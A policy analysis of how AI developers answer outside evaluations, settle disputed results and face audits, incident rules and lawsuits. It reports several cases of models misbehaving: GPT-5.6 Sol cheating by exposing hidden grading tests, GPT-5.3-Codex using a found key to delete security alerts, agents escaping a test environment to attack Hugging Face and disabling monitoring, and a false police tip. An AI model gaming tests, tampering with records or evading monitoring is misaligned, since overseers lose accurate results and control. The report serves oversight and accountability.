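### Weak findings, open flaws and empty replies

Developers' most obvious worry, and a fair one, is that they would spend their time answering bad research. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that tests of whole systems have more sources of variation. OpenAI also complains in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such tests may reveal little about an agent that works for hours with tools.

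At past rates, though, the burden would be small. The 179 significant findings in the Belfer Center's study covered 42 months, so the whole industry would have had to answer about four a month. The number would rise once evaluators could count on a reply. AI also makes findings easier to produce, as AISI's automatically written scenarios show. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless ones, many written with AI.

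Screening for completeness would remove the worst reports, and the public body could combine duplicates into one entry. It could also move evaluators that kept sending incomplete reports to the back of the queue. If a weak finding got through, the developer would only need to explain briefly what was wrong with the test. That explanation would be useful, since journalists and customers may already have read and believed the finding.

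The log could also help attackers by advertising unfixed flaws, though the danger depends on the type of finding. A working jailbreak is valuable to attackers, and even a notice that one exists might encourage them to look for it. A finding that a model sometimes exceeds its instructions is much less useful to them, and people using the model need to know about it immediately. The log could therefore publish behaviour findings at once and describe safeguard flaws only in general terms until the retest. In rare cases, such as a flaw that lets users get help with a biological weapon, the public body could delay the entry altogether. To keep delays from becoming permanent, it should have to renew each one every month and publish the number of entries it is holding back.

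Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A developer could accept every risk with the same two paragraphs written by a lawyer. The required contents would make this more awkward, because the developer would have to name the safeguards it relied on and say what evidence would change its mind. The public body could also mark inadequate replies as unacceptable, as the NTSB does. Over time, the log would show whether a developer had fixed most of its flaws or accepted nearly all of them.

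Fear of lawsuits would encourage empty replies. If a developer writes that it knows about a danger and accepts it, an injured person's lawyer will quote the sentence in court. US law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in civil suits for damages, partly so that investigators don't have to take sides. Legislators could give developers' answers similar protection, but victims would lose good evidence, and they may have every right to sue a company that knowingly left a danger in place. A narrower rule seems better. It would stop lawyers from using a developer's fix as proof that the earlier version was defective, but would not protect a decision to accept the risk.

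The duty could also make developers less willing to give evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues warn that extra demands and disclosure risks can discourage companies from taking part in voluntary assessments. A developer that refused access would still be subject to the rule, because researchers could report what they found in the public product, but the refusal would prevent some of the most informative tests. AISI could test Astra without its filters and read the model's full reasoning only because OpenAI gave it that access before release. A legislature that requires answers may therefore also have to require access, at least for government evaluators.

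## Settling disputed results

A developer that has to answer an outside finding may dispute it. How to settle the dispute depends on what the two sides disagree about. If they disagree about what happened in the test, such as whether the safeguards were on, logs or a rerun can usually settle it. If they agree on the events but disagree about the method, such as how to score the runs, how hard the testers tried or which version they should have tested, it helps most to see how the result changes under each reasonable method. If they accept the result but disagree about what the developer must do next, the answer depends on the wording of the developer's safety framework.

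Public arguments often mix up disputes about what happened with disputes about method. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own, which was a dispute about what happened that transcripts could have settled. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots were more useful than an internet search, which was a question about method that transcripts could not answer.

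### Logs and reruns

Test logs record the instructions a model received, what it did and what its tools returned. Sometimes they are needed just to correct a reporting error. The text of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to complete a hacking exercise called Leaked Token, but the results table attributes the success to GPT-5.2-Codex. The overall pass rates match the table, so the text is probably wrong, and someone with the logs could check in minutes.

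A capable model may tamper with the records of a test. In another exercise, GPT-5.3-Codex set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. The alerts were part of the exercise, not OpenAI's own record of the test, but a model that can delete them might also be able to delete that record. Testers should therefore copy logs to a system the model can't reach. They could also publish a hash of the logs straight after the test, so that outsiders could detect any later edits.

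Outsiders rarely see developers' test logs. After the Hugging Face attack, US congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or test environments, and whether monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had acknowledged earlier activity in May and June without saying how often it occurred, and had neither confirmed nor denied the disconnections. A related figure emerged only in November, in California's lawsuit against the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A regulator or evaluator could answer such questions by inspecting the logs in confidence, though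 the logs would have gaps where monitoring had been disconnected.

If the logs don't settle the dispute, somebody can rerun the test. This requires the same model version, instructions, tools and safeguards, so the developer has to keep old versions available. A few reruns without misbehaviour prove little. Astra misbehaved in 12% of runs in the earlier version of AISI's test, so anyone who repeated that test ten times would have a 28% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, assuming the runs were independent.

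### GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three estimates of its ability, the highest more than 20 times the lowest. All three came from the same runs, but each used a different way of scoring the runs in which Sol had cheated.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. According to METR (2026), the current set has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more.

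The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. A simple form of the curve is:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, Sol hid code in its draft submissions that exposed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the results with those runs left out and with them counted as successes.

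| How METR treated cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a result of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The scoring rule therefore determines whether Sol looks ordinary or far ahead of every rival.

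An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in 15, fails without cheating in 15 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers leave those runs out, and 75% if cheating counts as success. With b set to 1 and no other data, the formula gives horizons of about 5, 16 and 48 hours, so tripling the success rate multiplies the horizon by nine.

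METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out the two higher estimates, and the confidence interval around the lowest also extends well past 16 hours. The estimate that leaves out the cheating runs has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so its confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have changed the results.

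Each scoring rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure shows how well the model does within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success shows how often the model gets its work accepted by any means. That overstates its ability to do the work, although finding a hidden answer is itself a worrying skill. Leaving out the runs with cheating probably makes the model look better than it is, because models are likely to cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Leaving them out would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty.

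A report should therefore give all three figures, along with the share of runs that involved cheating and some examples. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours, readers might have thought the test had measured Sol fairly well. A critic with only the 270 hours could have claimed a huge leap in ability. Together, the three figures show that this test cannot be used to compare Sol with other models. Cheating does not always change the estimate this much. When METR tested GPT-5.4, removing the cheating lowered its estimate from about 13 hours to about six.

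METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable way to decide when one test fails, but it makes the conclusion depend partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

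### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

A month before METR's post, OpenAI published guidance on what makes an outside evaluation valid. OpenAI asks evaluators to specify which kind of claim they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how several models compare under the same conditions. It says evaluators should give a model good tools and a generous computing budget to find out what it can do, and keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed to compare models. AISI found that raising the computing budget tenfold on a set of hacking exercises improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget it tried.

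OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for problems that can distort a score, including cheating, refusals, broken tasks, answers the model has already seen, and deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by leading it to believe that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs it showed signs of suspecting that its alignment was being tested. Readers need both facts because the second makes the first less reassuring.

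Critics could accept most of this advice, which overlaps heavily with STREAM and would have obliged METR to do roughly what it did with Sol. They would have better grounds to object to the part about attackers' budgets. OpenAI rightly warns that testers with too much time or money may overstate a danger, but a developer could use the same argument to dismiss any successful attack as unrealistically expensive. The developer and the testers should agree on a budget before the test, based on what real attackers can afford.

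Critics might also object that OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. OpenAI asks for this because customers are likely to use the models that way. The request is sensible as an extra test, as long as evaluators can choose their own software for the rest.

The guidance also leaves out some of the hardest cases. OpenAI says in a footnote that the guidance does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour. It therefore does not cover cases like AISI's finding, published four months later, about Astra's unrequested attacks.

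The guidance would be fairer if developers applied it to their own claims. OpenAI asks evaluators for evidence that a test measures what they say it measures. Three months before making this request, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an important ability while admitting that it had no robust test for that ability.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three relevant tests.

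Days later the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the framework by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives or works against its developer. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had also broken California law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this.

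The dispute is about how to read a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to the risk column, a model with High cyber capability could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column lists the safeguards, including protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI took the autonomy condition to apply to that safeguard as well. In a note in the model's system card, it called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning.

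Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. Mowshowitz didn't either, and he believed that OpenAI had violated its framework (*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*).

The critics' reading is stronger than OpenAI's. The safeguards column limits one safeguard to external deployment and another to large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI evidently included conditions there when it wanted them, and it could have added one for autonomy. OpenAI's reading does have some support, because the column is headed "risk-specific", which ties each safeguard to the risk beside it.

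Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good reason to believe that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test or threshold for this, so it relied on its own experts' judgement and on proxy tests such as Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. Proxy tests can be useful, but a developer should explain why their results reflect the ability in question.

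The other evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave the model hacking scenarios that required planning over many stages, and it solved none of them. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model could keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that its own hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

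OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model could automate a whole attack, but for long-range autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the model had the ability. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It is hard to see how OpenAI could be unable to rule out automated attacks yet confident enough that the model lacked long-range autonomy to skip a safeguard.

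The two sides were closer on the facts than their public statements suggested. OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after it had happened, and that this would not have been adequate for the safeguards report the framework describes. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about when the safeguards became compulsory. A regulator that accepted the critics' reading could have decided the case from the documents, without rerunning any tests.

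### What happened to the claim

No regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on the Midas Project's claim. In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November, but the case centred on the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

That attack had revived the argument in July. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project pointed out that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack didn't prove his group had been right in February. But OpenAI could no longer use the same defence for its latest models. Casar asked the company how it had classified them,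 when, and whether the required safeguards were in place, and complained that he had received no answer.

By then OpenAI had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document has a cyber tier worded much like the old High level, but does not require a particular misalignment safeguard at that tier. OpenAI instead promises measures suited to the model and its use, "as appropriate". A complaint like the Midas Project's would be much harder to bring under that wording. If California ever pursues the February claim, it may first have to establish which document was OpenAI's legal framework at the time.

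Regulators could reduce such disputes by borrowing a rule from contract law, under which courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. A developer writes its own framework and can clarify it at any time before a release, so it is fair to interpret unclear wording against the developer. The drawback is that cautious lawyers would respond by removing ambitious promises. A regulator could limit this effect by applying the rule only when the developer had not published its interpretation before the release.

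### Four ways to settle a dispute

| Procedure | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement of agreed and disputed facts | Narrowing any dispute | Either side can refuse or stall |
| Replication by a third team | What happened, and whether a different setup changes the result | Needs access, time and money |
| Publication of both accounts | Method disputes with no single right answer | Readers have to judge for themselves |
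| Ruling by a regulator | What the developer must do | Needs legal power and technical staff |

A joint statement should usually come first because it takes little effort. English courts can order opposing expert witnesses to meet and write down what they agree on, what they don't, and why. A developer and an evaluator could do the same. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, they could have agreed on the model's cyber rating, the state of the monitoring and the lack of a robust autonomy test. That would have left two questions: what the framework meant and whether the proxy tests were good enough. If one side refused to take part, the other could publish its own version and note the refusal.

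Repeating a disputed test is worth the expense when the result could change somebody's mind. Before starting, the two sides and the team repeating the test should agree on the model version, instructions, number of runs and scoring, and on which results would support each side. Otherwise, the losing side will find a reason to reject the outcome. Neither side should choose the team alone. A public body could keep a list of qualified teams and let each side strike out names.

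Replication would have done little to settle the dispute over Sol's time horizon. A new team using the same tasks would probably have seen the same cheating and faced the same choice about how to score it. Publishing both accounts is more useful in such a dispute, provided each side reports the result under both methods. However, this can make a weak objection look as credible as a strong finding. A joint statement would help here too, because readers could see which facts the objector had already conceded.

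A regulator should rule on whether a developer has followed its framework, but not on whether Sol's horizon is 11 hours or 270. METR could not determine the horizon, a regulator has no special insight into it, and an official number might discourage further research. Compliance needs a binding answer because without one each company interprets its own promises, as OpenAI did in February. The regulator may still need scientific advice on whether a test supports the developer's case, but it can decide what evidence the framework requires.

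### When a company loses its auditor

US securities law already has a way to make such disagreements public without deciding who is right. When a listed company changes its auditor, it must normally file a public notice within four business days stating whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. The company must also describe any serious disagreements the two had in roughly the past two years about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. The test is whether the auditor would have mentioned the disagreement in its report if it had not been resolved, so resolved disagreements count too.

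The company has to give the former auditor a copy of its account of the disagreement, ask for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with it, and file that letter publicly. The company must also disclose whether it has allowed the former auditor to answer the new auditor's questions about the disagreement. These requirements make it harder to replace an auditor who objects with a more agreeable one who knows nothing about the dispute.

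A similar rule for AI would require a developer to publish a notice whenever an outside evaluation ended early or the evaluator stopped working with the developer. The notice would describe any serious disagreement about access, methods, conclusions or redactions, and the evaluator would publish a reply. The next evaluator could then ask the previous one what had gone wrong. The law would have to override confidentiality agreements as far as needed for the reply, but the evaluator could still leave out hazardous details and trade secrets.

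The rule would have to cover more situations than the one for auditors. Listed companies must have an auditor, so investors notice when one leaves. Many AI evaluations are voluntary and last a week or two, and a developer can choose not to invite the evaluator back. The notice should therefore also cover serious disagreements in evaluations that finished normally. Even then, some evaluators would keep quiet. Most auditor notices report no disagreement. An auditor who wants new clients has little reason to disagree publicly with an old one, and an evaluator that depends on a handful of developers for access has even less.

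## Verifying what developers say and enforcing the duty

The public would learn from a notice about a departing evaluator that two organisations disagreed, but not whether the developer's published account was true. To find that out, someone has to look at evidence the developer didn't publish. An auditor may get access to it, an employee may already have it, and a regulator can demand it. Sometimes an accident exposes a false account before any of them does.

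### What auditors can catch

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit and publish a redacted report. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. How much the audit reveals will depend on what the auditor can see and for how long.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that would tell readers how far to trust an audit:

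| Level | Typical access | What auditors could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks with the model, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with test logs, staff interviews and a partial view of the model's internals | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
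| 3. High | Years, with full access to models and decisions | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | The most sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with several teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Active attempts to deceive the auditors | In principle, no significant deception |

In January 2026, only the first level was feasible. The team expected the second to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought the top two might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. METR's continuing employee-like access at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than the first.

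The difference matters for unpublished tests. Auditors at the first level rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they would probably miss a bad result that the company's documents didn't mention. At the second level, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and read the logs. Suppose Tarn Labs ran 40 internal tests and left three bad results out of its system card. If an auditor picks 10 of the 40 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the three is:

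1 − (30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 59%

Checking 20 tests would raise the chance to about 88%, but this assumes that Tarn gave the auditor a complete list. If Tarn left the three tests off, the auditor could check every listed test and find nothing wrong. The auditor could look for unlisted tests in Tarn's computing records, though a small test might be hard to spot.

An annual audit also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after Mythos 5.1, so an Illinois audit could cover a model that most customers had stopped using by the time they read the report.

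Even a thorough auditor can only hold a company to the promises it has made. If Tarn's framework does not specify which score would be dangerous, an auditor might truthfully report that Tarn had followed it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors also judge companies against the law and the industry's best practices. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might benefit from greater demand for audits, but the proposed oversight would also apply to those organisations.

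### Incident reports and whistleblowers

An incident can reveal errors in a developer's published account even when nobody set out to check it. If a company has described its test environment as secure and an AI agent escapes from it, the description was wrong, or at least incomplete. Whether the public learns of the escape depends largely on how the law defines an incident.

California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Developers must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model escaping its developer's control counts only if this causes death or bodily injury. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased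 catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

Many alarming events would fall outside this definition. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that the company revealed this in October. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the incident unless somebody was hurt as a result. The EU Code is stricter about cyber incidents, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone was injured.

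A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has less to report. California partly makes up for this by letting the public report incidents too.

At the federal level, a task force created by President Trump has ordered all AI companies to report security incidents immediately, according to Infobae, citing Axios. Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed such reports in some cases.

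Whistleblowers can reveal deliberate concealment that auditors at the first two levels would probably miss. An employee who watched managers drop a bad result from a system card knows that the test took place, what it found and perhaps why they dropped it. But employees usually see only part of a company's work and can misunderstand a colleague's well-founded decision, so officials still need to check whistleblowers' accounts against documents.

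SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

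The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who overhears that a test result has disappeared would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. Neither law gives much protection to someone who goes to a newspaper. EU rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protect contractors and allow people to go public in some circumstances, such as when authorities fail to act on a report.

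### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 26 August it published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of how the agents behaved and reasoned. They reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

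That is far more than most companies publish about a failure, and outside investigators had examined the evidence. But the reports covered only one incident in depth, so readers could not tell whether it was an exception or the worst of many.

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the investigation as covering incidents involving OpenAI's models more generally. OpenAI offered less than the state was asking for. According to IBTimes UK, the company said at the time that it would provide information about the Hugging Face incident and what it had done in response.

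The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control but refused to give details about all of the incidents it knew of. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing some of the incidents.

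IBTimes UK points out that the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI itself and that nobody has confirmed these cases as 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. OpenAI has publicly described a few other incidents, such as the ones AISI found in its hacking exercise. But without a list giving the date, severity and outcome of each case, neither the state nor the public can tell how typical the Hugging Face attack was. OpenAI could probably provide this list without revealing how to repeat any of the attacks.

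### The lawsuit of 16 November

California claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim, so the state's allegations are still untested.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state also alleges that OpenAI was breaking its own internal policies at the time and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

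OpenAI rejects this account. It says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company points to its technical report, the independent report, its warnings to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It also says that it has created a framework for identifying and disclosing further cases, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

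OpenAI correctly says that it published a great deal and that its competitors have had similar incidents, but neither point shows whether it answered the state's questions about the other cases. Most of the publications it cites came after the attack, so they can't show that its earlier assurances were accurate. To judge their accuracy, a court would have to look at what OpenAI said, when it said it and what its staff knew.

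The state may find it hard to prove a general assurance false. People can disagree about whether monitoring was "robust", and courts often treat vague praise of a product as sales talk that nobody should rely on. A claim that OpenAI monitored every test continuously would be easier to disprove, because the logs would show any gaps.

SB 53 does not appear in the caption or introduction of the state's complaint. The caption cites only two older, more general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. SB 53 could still come into the case, because a violation of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

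Prosecutors have good reasons to use California's Unfair Competition Law against developers' misleading statements. SB 53's ban on such statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's own framework, and it exempts some statements made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whatever its subject and even if the company believed it.

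Bonta uses the alleged refusal to answer questions to argue that nobody outside the company knows the full extent of the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He does not bring it as a separate claim. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the information, since a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents before a trial. Bonta's office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reports, and both employees and outsiders may respond.

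Private groups have brought a wider case. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses as defendants. Public Citizen and two other groups joined the suit. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law, and they must first show that the practices caused them to lose money or property. That may be difficult for organisations that mainly argue that the public is in danger.

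### Federal and European inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the inquiry began earlier in the year. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, first reported that the agency demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Each request was more than 50 pages long.

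The requests cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The agency could then compare what the companies told customers with the companies' own records. Auditors who check only whether a company has followed its framework may never look at its advertising.

On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Infobae reported on 4 November that the agency had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had not given a date for the testimony. An investigation doesn't mean that either company has broken the law.

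The FTC's interest in METR could help or hurt efforts to verify what developers say. Developers have removed evidence from METR's public reports, but METR has seen it, so the FTC may learn things from METR that the public can't. But developers who expect an evaluator's notes to reach investigators may give the evaluator less access, or none.

Even when a regulator can demand documents, people may disagree about what they mean. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face agents is hard to reconcile with a simple version of that view, because nobody had told the agents to attack another company. A regulator needs technical staff to judge such evidence, and it should publish enough of its reasoning for outsiders to challenge it.

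The European Commission can demand documents and information from developers and test their models itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine them, including for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. This gives it an advantage over California, because if a developer replied with only blog posts, the Commission could open a case about the reply itself without first proving that the developer's testing was unsafe.

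Stock markets also put pressure on developers to disclose risks. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that Anthropic's planned share sale could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. In its filing, the company warned that the FTC's inquiry might bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so a company has a strong reason to be frank about risks to its business, but less reason to be frank about risks that would fall mostly on other people.

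### What a violation costs

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The attorney general |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders and repayment of money | Public prosecutors; private plaintiffs can seek only orders and repayment |
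| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about every 13 minutes. OpenAI probably takes in more than $40 billion a year now. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) bases its figure on unnamed sources. At $70 billion a year, the fine would equal about seven and a half minutes of revenue. Both times assume that revenue arrives evenly through the year.

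The EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion on turnover of $40 billion and $2.1 billion on $70 billion. But the Commission has to use turnover from the previous financial year, which greatly lowers the maximum for a company growing this fast. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at just over $20 billion in 2025, so a fine decided in 2026 could not be much more than $600 million and would probably be less.

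Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $70 billion has a bad test result, and publishing it would delay a new model by two weeks. The model would raise revenue by 10%, so the delay would cost about $270 million in sales. A fine of $1 million would not deter the developer from withholding the result, even if it were certain to pay. A fine of $600 million would outweigh the lost sales if the chance of having to pay were higher than about 45%. Sales aren't profit, and regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, but the example shows why a large fine still needs auditors or whistleblowers to make detection likely.

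The $2,500 penalty in California's lawsuit could add up to a large sum, because a court can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a related one. It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety statements could produce a similar count. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the practices. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models might cost the company more than any fine.

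The FTC can send companies 50-page demands, but under its general powers it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

### Will developers publish less?

Liability for published statements could make developers say less. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a research report, published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A transparency law should encourage such candid disclosures, but their use in the complaint gives OpenAI's lawyers a concrete reason to worry about them.

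The state, however, is suing OpenAI over its reassurances, not those admissions, which it uses as evidence that the reassurances were misleading. A company that had published the same problems without claiming that its testing was secure would have been in a better position. Liability therefore discourages some statements that the public doesn't need.

A cautious company may publish neither the reassurances nor the problems. SB 53 gives it an incentive to do this because the law requires only summaries and penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. After the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI moved from specific safeguards to measures "as appropriate". Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the change shows how a company can reduce its exposure to penalties.

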